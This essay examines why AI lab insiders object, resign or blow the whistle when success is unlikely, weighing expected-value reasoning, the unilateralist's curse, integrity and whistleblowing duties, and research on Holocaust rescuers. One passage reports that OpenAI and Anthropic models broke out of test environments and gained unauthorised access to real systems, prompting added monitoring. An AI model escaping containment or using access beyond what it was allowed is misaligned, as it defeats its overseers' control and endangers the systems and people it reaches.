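# Why AI lab employees act on safety concerns when they are unlikely to change the outcome

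## What insiders can do about a safety concern, and what it costs them

For years, employees of companies building the most advanced AI systems have warned that those systems could be dangerous. Some told their managers, and some told the public. A few gave up their jobs and a great deal of money to do it, though they had little reason to think another warning would change much.

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who knows such a company's work from within. Costly dissent means openly opposing one's organisation at a real risk to income, career, legal position or friendships.

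Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it had more than 5,000 employees. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and later fell towards $1 trillion. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. An employee who believes that AI is dangerous therefore agrees with the company's public position, and the disputes are about what the company should do given that danger.

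### What employees object to

Some concerns are about testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in 2024 that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper tests. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), which is sympathetic to the employees but calls for more detail from them, says this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times article that reported it.

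Other concerns are about security and containment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

Employees also complain that a company has drifted from its purpose. William Saunders joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety researcher, hoping it would be working on questions such as whether democracy can survive once machines do most of the work. In June 2024 he said to TIME that the company was now putting "the next new shiny product" ahead of those questions.

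The last kind of concern is the race between the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety. This concern is hard for an employer to fix because no single company controls the race.

Much of this conduct is lawful, which limits what an insider can do about it. An engineer who sees a colleague falsify a document that the company must file with a regulator has evidence of an offence, and can take it to an official whose job is to examine it. If the same engineer sees managers cut a model's safety testing from eight weeks to two, the danger may be far greater, but the managers are free to do it unless a rule or binding promise fixes the length of the tests. Kokotajlo told TIME that existing whistleblower protections did not help because the industry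 was hardly regulated, so there were no rules about many of the dangerous things a company might do. Legislators have since narrowed this gap between what is dangerous and what is prohibited, but they have not closed it. Some concerns also give an investigator nothing to examine. Coxon, for example, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would lead to later.

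### Eight things an insider can do

The options below run roughly from the least exposed to the most exposed, by how openly the employee breaks with the company.

1. **Internal objection.** The employee argues the point with a manager or in a meeting.
2. **Formal internal report.** The employee takes the concern to a channel that exists for the purpose. OpenAI, for instance, pointed in 2024 to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*.
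3. **Refusal to do a task.** The employee stays but declines to, say, approve a test result. A manager can ignore an objection more easily than a refusal.
4. **Signed letter.** The employee joins others in a public statement. About half the signatories of a 2024 letter by OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff withheld their names.
5. **Resignation in silence.** Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024, a few months after voting to dismiss the chief executive. He did not explain himself in public, so outsiders could only guess at his reasons.
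6. **Resignation with a public warning.** The employee leaves and says why.
7. **Report to a regulator.** The employee gives information about the company to officials, who may have the power to demand more.
8. **Leak.** The employee passes confidential material to a journalist or the public without permission. OpenAI reportedly fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking in April 2024.

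The order is debatable in places. Resigning silently usually costs more money than signing a letter, and a confidential report to a regulator may be safer than an angry public post if a statute covers the report.

According to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide for employers, the great majority of employees who report a bad practice tell someone inside the organisation and want no bad publicity. If the organisation punishes or discourages them, the practice typically gets worse until someone feels bound by conscience to go to the press or a government agency. External disclosures therefore often concern problems that were first reported internally.

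### Exit, voice and whistleblowing

The standard vocabulary for these choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, organisation or country is going wrong, people can leave without trying to repair it (exit) or speak up in order to repair it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes them more inclined to stay and speak up.

Hirschman thought that Americans had a marked preference for "the neatness of exit over the messiness and heartbreak of voice". The founding of Anthropic fits the pattern well, since a group of dissatisfied people left and built their own organisation. Hirschman also thought that when the most valuable members of an organisation leave, the voice of those who remain gets weaker, because the people most likely to notice a decline and object to it have gone.

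Hirschman also expected immigrants who had gone through a lot to get in to put off admitting any doubts, then speak with unusual force once they could no longer suppress them. If the same holds for a researcher who worked for years to reach a frontier AI company, we should expect a long silence followed by a loud break with the company.

Whistleblowing is a narrower idea. Most later researchers use the definition that the management scholars Near and Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), in which a current or former member of an organisation discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act. Near and Miceli add that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, and so must rely on informal kinds of power. They count internal reports as well as external ones, although some scholars of the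 time reserved the word for people who reported outside the organisation.

The word "illegitimate" matters most for AI. Near and Miceli take it from the sociologist Max Weber. An organisation's action is legitimate if its members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. In their example, some firms once required employees to buy company products, and the rule stopped being legitimate when employees refused to accept it. A practice can therefore be illegitimate without being a crime. But someone who only wants to improve a legitimate practice they dislike is not a whistleblower in this sense, and Near and Miceli classify that as another form of dissidence.

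Coxon's resignation is hard to classify. News reports called him a whistleblower, but his post on X revealed no secrets, and the companies had already published the incidents that worried him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger kept his job after putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

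Coxon meets most of the definition of a whistleblower. He was a member of the organisation and could not change its course. His complaint was about legitimacy in Weber's sense. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He also reached people who could act, since Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. But he disclosed little new information. The closest he came was his testimony that the builders sincerely hold these fears, which sceptics had put down to marketing. "Whistleblower" therefore fits him only on a generous reading, and Hirschman's terms fit him better. Hirschman remarked that the hippies, by making their exit so spectacular, came closer to voice than earlier Americans who had simply moved away. Coxon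 made a similar exit with a post that reached more than 100 million people overnight.

The other hard case is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The headline of ABC7's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates the request, which was for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown.

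This is voice, but it is hard to call it whistleblowing. Amodei has more authority over Anthropic than anyone, and the signatories accused no employer of wrongdoing. They blamed competitive pressure, which no employer controls, for keeping each company and country from slowing down alone. Signing beside the chief executive was also hardly risky dissent for a junior engineer at Anthropic. The 2024 letter comes much closer to the definition of whistleblowing, because its signatories objected to things their employers could change at once, such as agreements that forbade former staff to criticise the company.

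### What dissent costs

The largest cost is usually equity (shares or rights to shares), which makes up much of an employee's compensation at frontier AI companies. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026.

An employee's shares vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them gradually. Many companies also set a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the first quarter of the package vests after one year. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Anthropic's cliff was six months in 2026, according to Coxon.

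Take an invented package of $4 million that vests over four years in equal monthly parts, about $83,000 a month. An employee who leaves keeps the following:

| Month of leaving | 12-month cliff | 6-month cliff | No cliff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $333,000 |
| 6 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 11 | $0 | $917,000 | $917,000 |
| 18 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |

An employee who leaves after 18 months loses the unvested $2.5 million, or more if the share price has risen since the grant. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before the cliff. On these made-up figures, he would have kept none of his Anthropic equity, but would have had half a million dollars of it if he had stayed until the cliff. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI's managers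 removed the cliff so that new employees could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. Whether or not anyone intended it, the change also means that employees who dissent early lose less equity.

At OpenAI, even vested equity, which an employee has already earned, has not always been safe. Until 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it, and Saunders signed one to keep the right to sell his shares. OpenAI later told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but when he gave his interview he still thought that "I might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars". Employees of a private company depend on it for chances to sell their shares, so management has leverage even over people who left long ago, though less once the company is listed on a stock market.

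Saunders and Kokotajlo both said that broad confidentiality agreements made it legally risky to speak even where no non-disparagement agreement applied. An employee may not know which facts the agreement covers, and finding out in court is expensive. Dismissal can also threaten a foreign employee's right to live in the country. A worker in the United States on an employer-sponsored H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave.

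The harm to an insider's reputation is harder to judge. The field is small and the same people move among a handful of companies, so a reputation for indiscretion spreads. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to the 2024 letter, arguing that safety work there depended on colleagues knowing that "we will keep their confidences". But Jan Leike, who quit OpenAI in May 2024 with a public complaint about its safety culture, found a job at Anthropic. Moving to a rival is possible for a critic of one company, but it doesn't help someone like Coxon, who objected to the whole race. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

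An employee who resigns gives up whatever influence they had inside the lab, including a say in the next decision about testing or release. One who stays and objects may also lose influence, but more slowly, as managers stop inviting them to the meetings where such decisions are made.

### A private cost and a shared benefit

Dissent is puzzling when these losses are compared with the possible gains. The person who dissents bears the losses alone, and some are certain, because an employee who leaves forfeits any unvested shares that day. The benefit is uncertain and would be shared by everyone, so colleagues who kept quiet would be just as safe and would still have their equity.

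Near and Miceli would not predict much dissent when speaking up is unlikely to change the outcome. In their model, a person deciding whether to speak up weighs how likely each result is and how much they want or fear it. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80 percent of respondents put the prospect that a report would achieve something among their two most important motives, while about 40 percent chose protection from retaliation. Near and Miceli suggest that people may not act at all without some prospect of success.

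A federal employee who reports a fraudulent contract can imagine succeeding, because someone higher up can cancel it. An AI researcher worried about the race between AI companies has less reason to expect success, because even if they persuaded their own company to stop, its competitors could carry on. Many insiders give this as their reason for continuing the work.

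## Whether it makes sense to act when success is unlikely

An insider might expect a warning to fail for any of three reasons. Perhaps nobody will listen. Perhaps people will listen, but the company or the government will carry on as before. Or perhaps the company will change course, but the catastrophe will happen anyway because a competitor builds the same system a few months later. These outcomes can have very different probabilities in a single case.

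Coxon's resignation post reached an audience, and one senator promised a bill in response. But most bills never become law, and a US law would not bind a company in China. Coxon was therefore far more likely to get people to listen than to change policy, and even less likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Whether people listen also depends on whom the insider tells. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, describes the case of Jeff Morris, who worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia while its financial planners were knowingly giving harmful advice to elderly customers. Morris spent five years trying to get the bank and the regulator to deal with it. In 2013 he went to the press. The bank then fired the planners involved, and a major public inquiry into the industry followed. During those five years Morris had good grounds for thinking that reporting was hopeless, but he had only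 learned that two particular audiences would not act. (We know about Morris because he succeeded, so his case is a poor guide to the average.)

If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the right people listen to a warning, and a 1 in 100 chance that they then change a policy, the warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the policy. This estimate does not account for how much the change would reduce the danger.

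### The expected-value argument

The simplest argument for acting at long odds uses expected value, which is the average result of an act, counting each possible result in proportion to its probability. With invented numbers, it goes like this:

1. We should judge an act by its expected value.
2. A very small probability gets a very small weight, but the weight is never zero.
3. The insider's warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a safety policy adopted.
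4. The policy would lower the risk that AI kills everyone, about 8 billion people, by 1 in 10,000.
5. The cost to the insider is smaller than the expected benefit to everyone else.

The expected benefit is 8 billion × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 800 lives. Few people would say that a career and a few million dollars are worth more than 800 lives, so the insider should speak up.

The figure of 800 people saved is an average. The warning has a one in ten million chance of preventing the catastrophe and saving everyone. Otherwise it makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, so the insider should expect never to see a result.

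People tend to resist the second premise, which the philosopher Derek Parfit defended. Several writers had argued that even someone who wants to do the most good should ignore tiny chances, and so has no reason to vote or to support a revolutionary movement. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, answered with a calculation about a US presidential election. Suppose that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result, and that there are 200 million Americans. If the better candidate's victory would bring the average American a net benefit of *b*, the expected benefit of the vote is 200 million × *b* ÷ 100 million, or 2*b*. Voting is then worthwhile if *b* is more than half the burden of voting.

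His other example is closer to an AI researcher's position. Most of us would not call a nuclear engineer irrational for worrying about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even if the same chance of killing one person perhaps deserves no attention. Parfit wrote that the large number of people "roughly cancels out" the smallness of the chance.

Some decision theorists propose ignoring any possibility that is sufficiently improbable. Barrington (2022) discusses this strategy, which he calls discounting, in *Deontological decision theory*. One attraction is that it gives people who think certain duties are absolute a way to act when almost any act carries a tiny chance of violating one of them.

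The rule of ignoring very small probabilities is hard to apply to a warning, because the result depends on how the warning is described. The same warning could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing a policy, which is not especially small, and a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing human extinction, which might fall below the cutoff. The rule also causes a problem when many people follow it. If a thousand insiders each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the policy, and none of them speaks up because the chance is so small, they give up a 63 percent chance that at least one would have succeeded.

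So I think the second premise survives, in the limited sense that low odds alone are no reason to stay silent.

The fifth premise holds almost automatically once the calculation includes billions of lives, which should make us a little suspicious. The same calculation would support nearly any act with a slight chance of helping, including theft or lying to a legislature.

### Backfiring, staying and guesswork

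Suppose a warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, its expected benefit is 800 lives. What the insider stands to lose personally barely changes that figure, but the possibility of making things worse changes it a great deal. If the warning is equally likely to raise the risk by the same amount, the expected benefit falls to zero.

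Acting on a safety concern could make things worse. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also reveals to competitors that such a model is possible, and managers who fear leaks may let fewer employees see test results. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a cautionary example from physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

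The value of speaking out also depends on what the insider would otherwise have done. If a public warning means losing the job, its value is the good it does minus the good the insider would have done by staying and arguing internally. The table keeps the same invented policy and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved by speaking out |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of success, no other effects | 800 |
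| Equal chance of backfiring | 0 |
| Backfiring half as likely as success | 400 |
| No backfiring, but staying has a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning the same policy | 400 |
| No backfiring, but staying has a 1 in 500 chance of winning the same policy | −800 |

An insider should also lower their estimate of how much their own warning would help if a colleague is about to give the same one, unless a second warning would add to the first.

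All of these probabilities are guesses. Parfit noted that the chance of casting a decisive vote is difficult to estimate, and elections at least have past results and a fixed rule for deciding the winner from the votes. Resignations from AI companies have no comparable record. Suppose an insider thinks the chance of changing the policy is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and that the policy would reduce the risk by between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The expected benefit is then anywhere from 80,000 lives to less than a tenth of a life.

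That range matters less than uncertainty about whether the warning would help or harm. If it is more likely to help, even a low estimate may justify a small act such as signing a letter. If the insider can't tell which is more likely, having more lives at stake doesn't strengthen the case for acting, because the possible harm grows along with the possible benefit. It therefore helps to ask what could go wrong and to choose a form of warning that makes it less likely, such as one that leaves out technical details a competitor could use.

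### One insider among many

So far we have assumed that the insider acts alone. In practice, many colleagues have seen similar evidence, which has two opposing effects on whether it makes sense to act.

One argument for acting when success is unlikely is that small contributions can add up. Parfit adapted an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover in which many donors each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among many wounded men in a desert. Any one donor's pint gives each man only a single extra drop. If we ignore benefits that small, we have to conclude that every pint is wasted, even though together they give the men water to drink.

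A public warning can work in the same way, by slightly shifting many people's opinions. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and persons*, thought this kind of influence had become normal, since each of us can now have "real though small effects on thousands or millions of people". Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that we should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but found Parfit's three main arguments for this highly questionable. An insider need not settle this dispute. Parfit distinguished tiny benefits from tiny chances, and although one can plausibly deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, a tiny chance is still a chance. If enough signatures would move a legislator, each signature has some chance of being decisive.

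In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) lists the "share-of-the-total" view among the mistakes Parfit identified. On this view, each of the 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gets credit for 1/1,171 of whatever it achieves. But someone deciding whether to sign needs to know what their own signature would add. That might be a lot for the first well-known researcher but almost nothing for the 1,171st person, who might do more good by spending the time on something else.

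Having more people who could act is also a reason for caution, because of what Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people could each take some step without the others' agreement, all of them want what is best for everyone, and each will act if they estimate that the step would do more good than harm. Everyone's estimate contains some error. If the step is harmful, it will still be taken if even one person overestimates its value enough, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

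In their model, nobody is selfish or biased, and each person's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1, meaning the step is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the step is good. With *N* people, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50 percent for four people and 97 percent for twenty.

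The unilateralist's curse applies most clearly to leaks, because one person can publish a document that nobody can withdraw. It applies less to a resignation with a public warning, which colleagues can answer and readers can discount. It may also apply to the companies. In an example from "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity", nineteen of twenty nations decide against cooling the planet with aerosols and the twentieth goes ahead. If the nations were AI companies, the most optimistic one would build the dangerous system, and an insider who objected would be opposing the company's unilateral act.

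Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy:

- **Talking first.** People share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be awkward for a leaker, since sharing the information may be the very thing in dispute.
- **Correcting one's own estimate.** Each person assumes that they are the most optimistic member of the group and asks whether the step would still look good. In a version of the model where good and bad steps are equally common, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.
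- **Deferring to the group.** A person may keep their own opinion but follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would agree.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the hopelessness of the US position in Vietnam, is a hard case for the advice to imagine a vote before acting alone. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. That seems wrong. One reply is that the imagined voters should include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. Another is that we may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest.

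They also concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically, because people were otherwise too deferential. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their principle. The concession seems important for AI companies, where equity and confidentiality agreements already discourage people from speaking. An employee who could lose millions will usually act only on a strong belief, so the financial risk has some of the same effect as the higher threshold in the model. It is a crude filter, since it also stops people who are right but cannot afford the loss.

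Colleagues' silence is also hard to interpret. In the model, people who don't act have judged the step to be harmful, but real colleagues may be silent because they are afraid or think nothing will change. An insider who imagines a vote should therefore ask how colleagues would vote if they faced no personal risk, and where possible ask them privately.

### Reasons that do not depend on success

The discussion so far has been about warnings as a means to an end. Many people who dissent would instead say that they could not go on taking part or could not stay silent.

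The best-known defence of this attitude is in Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that the research will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it with more zeal. If only results matter, George should take the job, since he would slow the research and feed his family.

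Williams thought this reasoning overlooked integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's convictions and actions. Opposing these weapons is one of the commitments George has built his life around. If he has to set it aside whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams also held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, even if someone else will do the job if we don't.

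AI researchers often hear the colleague's argument, usually in the form that a less careful person would take their place. Williams gives them a reason to refuse anyway, but it depends on what the researcher is committed to. Someone who has devoted a career to making AI safe might act with more integrity by staying. George also only has to turn down a job, and nothing in the example obliges him to denounce the laboratory, so integrity supports refusing or resigning more directly than it supports a public warning.

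Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that we are accountable for what a group does when we intentionally take part in it, whatever difference our own part makes. In the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, for example, so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, no crew member would be responsible for any of it.

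An engineer at a company with thousands of employees is in a similar position, since the next model would probably arrive at about the same time without them. On Kutz's view, that does not excuse them. But his principle applies only if the group is doing something wrong, and AI researchers disagree about whether these companies are. Someone who believes that a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer will not feel complicit.

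Speaking out needs a different defence. In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, the philosopher Thomas Hill (1991) considers protest against a serious injustice when there is no reasonable hope of ending it or of touching anyone's conscience. Some people admire such protest and say that one cannot stand silently by. Others think it foolish and suspect the protester of a self-righteous wish to be, or to appear, morally "pure". Hill finds the critics' attitude easier to explain than the admirers', because the critics judge acts by their probable consequences.

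In *Symbolic Value*, Adams (1997) tries to explain why it can make sense to act when success is unlikely, using a story about Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German theologian who resisted Hitler. In June 1940 Bonhoeffer was in a café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when a loudspeaker announced the surrender of France. The other customers jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute and whispered to Bethge to raise his arm too, saying they would have to run risks for very different things now. He was moving from public protest to secret conspiracy, for which the Nazis later executed him.

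Adams doesn't condemn the salute, but thinks it would also have been admirable to refuse it, even though refusing would probably have achieved nothing. He argues that a large part of being good is being for good things and against bad ones, and that it is hard to be against something without ever expressing it. A person who hides their opposition for long enough may begin to wonder how real it is. It seems this could happen to a worried employee after several years of polite silence.

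The obvious objection is that a protester's integrity matters little compared with the harm to the victims. Thau (2023) raises this objection in *What's the Point of Protest?* against the people who marched against the Iraq war under the slogan "Not in Our Name". She argues that they were trying to stop the war and should have tried harder, and that any integrity they preserved "means nothing next to" more than 300,000 deaths.

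Adams accepts much of this. He thinks that always putting symbolic value first would be selfish, and that when there is a realistic chance of preventing something terrible, taking that chance is usually the better way to oppose it. Refusing to salute would have been irresponsible if Bonhoeffer had a unique opportunity to bring down the regime by posing as a Nazi, but it might have been the best thing left to do if there was no hope of successful resistance.

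Low odds of success weaken the expected-value argument for an AI insider to speak out, but they strengthen the symbolic argument if everything else the insider could do is also unlikely to work. The risk of backfiring still matters, because a protest that makes AI more dangerous is a poor way to stand up for AI safety.

### When there is a duty to blow the whistle

An employee can have a reason to speak without having a duty to do so. The standard account of that duty comes from the business ethicist Richard De George. Whistleblowing needs justification, Novakovic explains, because it usually breaks a promise of confidentiality and can harm colleagues. De George holds that it is permissible when three conditions are met: the firm will do serious harm to its employees or the public, the employee has told a supervisor, and the employee has then exhausted the internal procedures.

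Two further conditions turn the permission into a duty. The employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and solid grounds for expecting that disclosure "will (probably) prevent the harm at reasonable cost", in the wording of TU Delft's teaching material.

This last condition rests on an ordinary idea about how much we owe to strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* (2016) links whistleblowing to a general duty to try to prevent harm, which is strongest when our efforts are likely to succeed and require little sacrifice. On this account, speaking out is admirable but optional for a whistleblower who expects to lose a career and achieve nothing.

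The philosopher Michael Davis (1996) argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that De George's account does not fit the people it is supposed to describe, because the exceptions are so numerous that they "swamp the rule". His main case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly argued against the launch in January 1986, but he testified to a presidential commission only afterwards, when it was too late to save the seven astronauts. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misreads both the theory and the case. Honest testimony might also prevent the next accident.

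Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis's observation that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". He concludes that their obligation comes from complicity. Roughly, people must reveal what they learned through their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily if they have a justified and true belief that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Davis does not require that speaking will prevent anything.

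A hypothetical researcher has documents showing that managers cut a model's safety testing from eight weeks to two. She has complained internally without result, and she thinks going public has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing anything. On De George's account she may go public but has no duty to, because she probably wouldn't succeed. Someone persuaded by Parfit might object that success needn't be probable when so many lives are at stake, since a 1 in 1,000 chance can still have a large expected benefit. On Davis's account she has to speak, whatever her odds, if cutting the tests was a serious moral wrong and her own work helps to put the model into use.

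The accounts also differ on a payroll clerk at the same company who comes across the documents. He has little or no duty under Davis's theory because his work contributes almost nothing to the model, but he could have a duty under De George's if he has good reason to think that a regulator would act on what he found.

Coxon's case is harder for both De George and Davis. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he had no documents of the kind De George requires, and no single company could end the race that worried him. Under Davis's theory, Coxon had a duty to speak only if taking part in the race is itself a serious moral wrong, however sincerely he believed he had one. If it is such a wrong, many of the colleagues who stayed also have a duty to speak.

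Davis's theory could also imply that people who resign in silence still have a duty to speak. They contribute no new work, but the company keeps their code and methods and may use them in its models for years. It is less clear how speaking would end their complicity if the company kept using the work.

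## What set Holocaust rescuers apart as people

Some of the most detailed evidence on who will make a sacrifice for a small chance of success comes from the non-Jews who helped Jews survive the Nazi occupation of Europe. They risked far more than their careers. In Poland the Germans could kill a rescuer's family along with the rescuer, and in France or the Netherlands a rescuer risked being sent to a concentration camp. The Jews they helped were often strangers who had nothing to offer in return.

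Research on rescuers was partly a reaction to the years after the war, when psychologists wrote much more about prejudice, obedience and the authoritarian personality than about people who refused to go along. Samuel Oliner also had a personal reason to study rescuers. In 1942, when he was twelve, the Germans emptied the Polish ghetto where his family lived. He escaped, and a peasant woman named Balwina helped him take a false identity and find work on a farm. He later became a sociologist, and in 1982 he and his wife Pearl, a professor of education, began a large study of how people like Balwina differed from their neighbours.

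### Who counted as a rescuer

The Oliners called an act altruistic if it met four criteria: it aimed to help someone else, it involved high risk or sacrifice, it brought no external reward, and it was voluntary. Someone who hid a family for money, even at great risk, would not qualify. An outsider can check these criteria without knowing what the rescuer was thinking.

The Oliners relied mainly on Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, to find people who did qualify. According to *The Psychology of Altruism*, the theologian James Fowler's review of their book in First Things, a commission of eighteen members decides whom to honour, using documents, interviews, and evidence from survivors or their friends and relatives. It had recognised about 5,500 rescuers when the Oliners began. Recognised rescuers made up 95 percent of their sample, and the team found the rest through its own interviews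 with survivors.

Rescuers were rare. Pearl Oliner's introduction to *Embracing the Other* (Oliner, Oliner and colleagues, 1992) puts them at no more than half of one percent of the occupied population, even on the most generous estimates. Their total number is very uncertain. *Fact Sheet on Holocaust Rescue* gives 500,000 to a million helpers across Europe, while *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust* (Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley, 2005) cites an estimate of 100,000. Whole families often sheltered one person together, which makes counting harder.

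Finding rescuers through survivors also leaves out most failed rescue attempts. If the Germans killed a rescuer along with the people they were hiding, there may have been nobody left to testify. Facing History & Ourselves writes in *Understanding Rescue* that "we will never hear all the stories" of those who tried and failed. The research therefore mostly describes people whose help worked, who have good reason to trust their own judgement.

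### The Oliners' comparison

Samuel and Pearl Oliner's *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) compares 406 rescuers with 126 non-rescuers. Their team also interviewed 150 survivors, partly to check the rescuers' accounts. According to Westhues's 1996 review of the book, the Oliners matched the non-rescuers to the rescuers by age, sex, education and where they had lived during the war. They классified 53 non-rescuers as "actives" because they said they had joined the resistance or given Jews some help. Nearly all the others said they had done nothing out of the ordinary and were classified as "bystanders".

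The interview had more than 450 items, 42 of them from standard psychological scales. It covered the childhood home, the parents' values and discipline, friendships, and life before, during and after the war.

Rescuers and non-rescuers were similar in several respects. By the start of the war, both groups knew about the Nazi attacks on Jews. The Oliners judged that helping would have been no riskier for non-rescuers than it was for rescuers. The groups differed little in wealth, although owning a house with a good hiding place helped. About 90 percent of each group had grown up affiliated with a religious institution, and the Oliners concluded that religiosity was at best weakly related to rescue.

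Almost everyone knew what was happening, so rescuers differed from others in how they responded to it. Zuzanna Smolenska and Janusz Reykowski, two Polish psychologists who worked with the Oliners' data, describe three reactions in their chapter of Oliner and colleagues' book. Some non-rescuers remembered the persecution simply as a set of facts. Non-rescuers also quite commonly felt compassion; they cried, felt horror and condemned the persecution, but did nothing. Rescuers tended to see something that needed doing, such as finding a hiding place, getting false documents or teaching someone a Catholic prayer.

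The Oliners' main explanation was extensivity, which combines a tendency to form committed relationships (attachment) with a readiness to accept obligations to many different kinds of people (inclusiveness). Rescuers felt obliged to people well outside their families and own groups. Bystanders had moral principles too, but felt obligations mainly towards people within those groups.

Einolf (2010), in *Does extensivity form part of the altruistic personality*, explains how the Oliners arrived at the idea of extensivity. They used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce about 150 variables to 27, and then reduced those to four: strength of family attachment, having Jewish friends, broad social commitments, and egalitarian values. Rescuers scored higher on average on all four. But the Oliners never measured extensivity directly, and having Jewish friends is only partly about character.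 Someone with Jewish friends may have been unusually open to outsiders, or may simply have lived near Jews.

Compared with non-rescuers, rescuers also remembered their parents putting less emphasis on obedience and more on caring for others. Rescuers recalled less physical punishment and more reasoning, and they used the word "explained" most often for how their parents corrected them. Non-rescuers were more likely to remember their parents punishing them to vent anger. The Oliners thought that a parent who reasons with a child, when hitting would be easier, shows the child how the strong should treat the weak.

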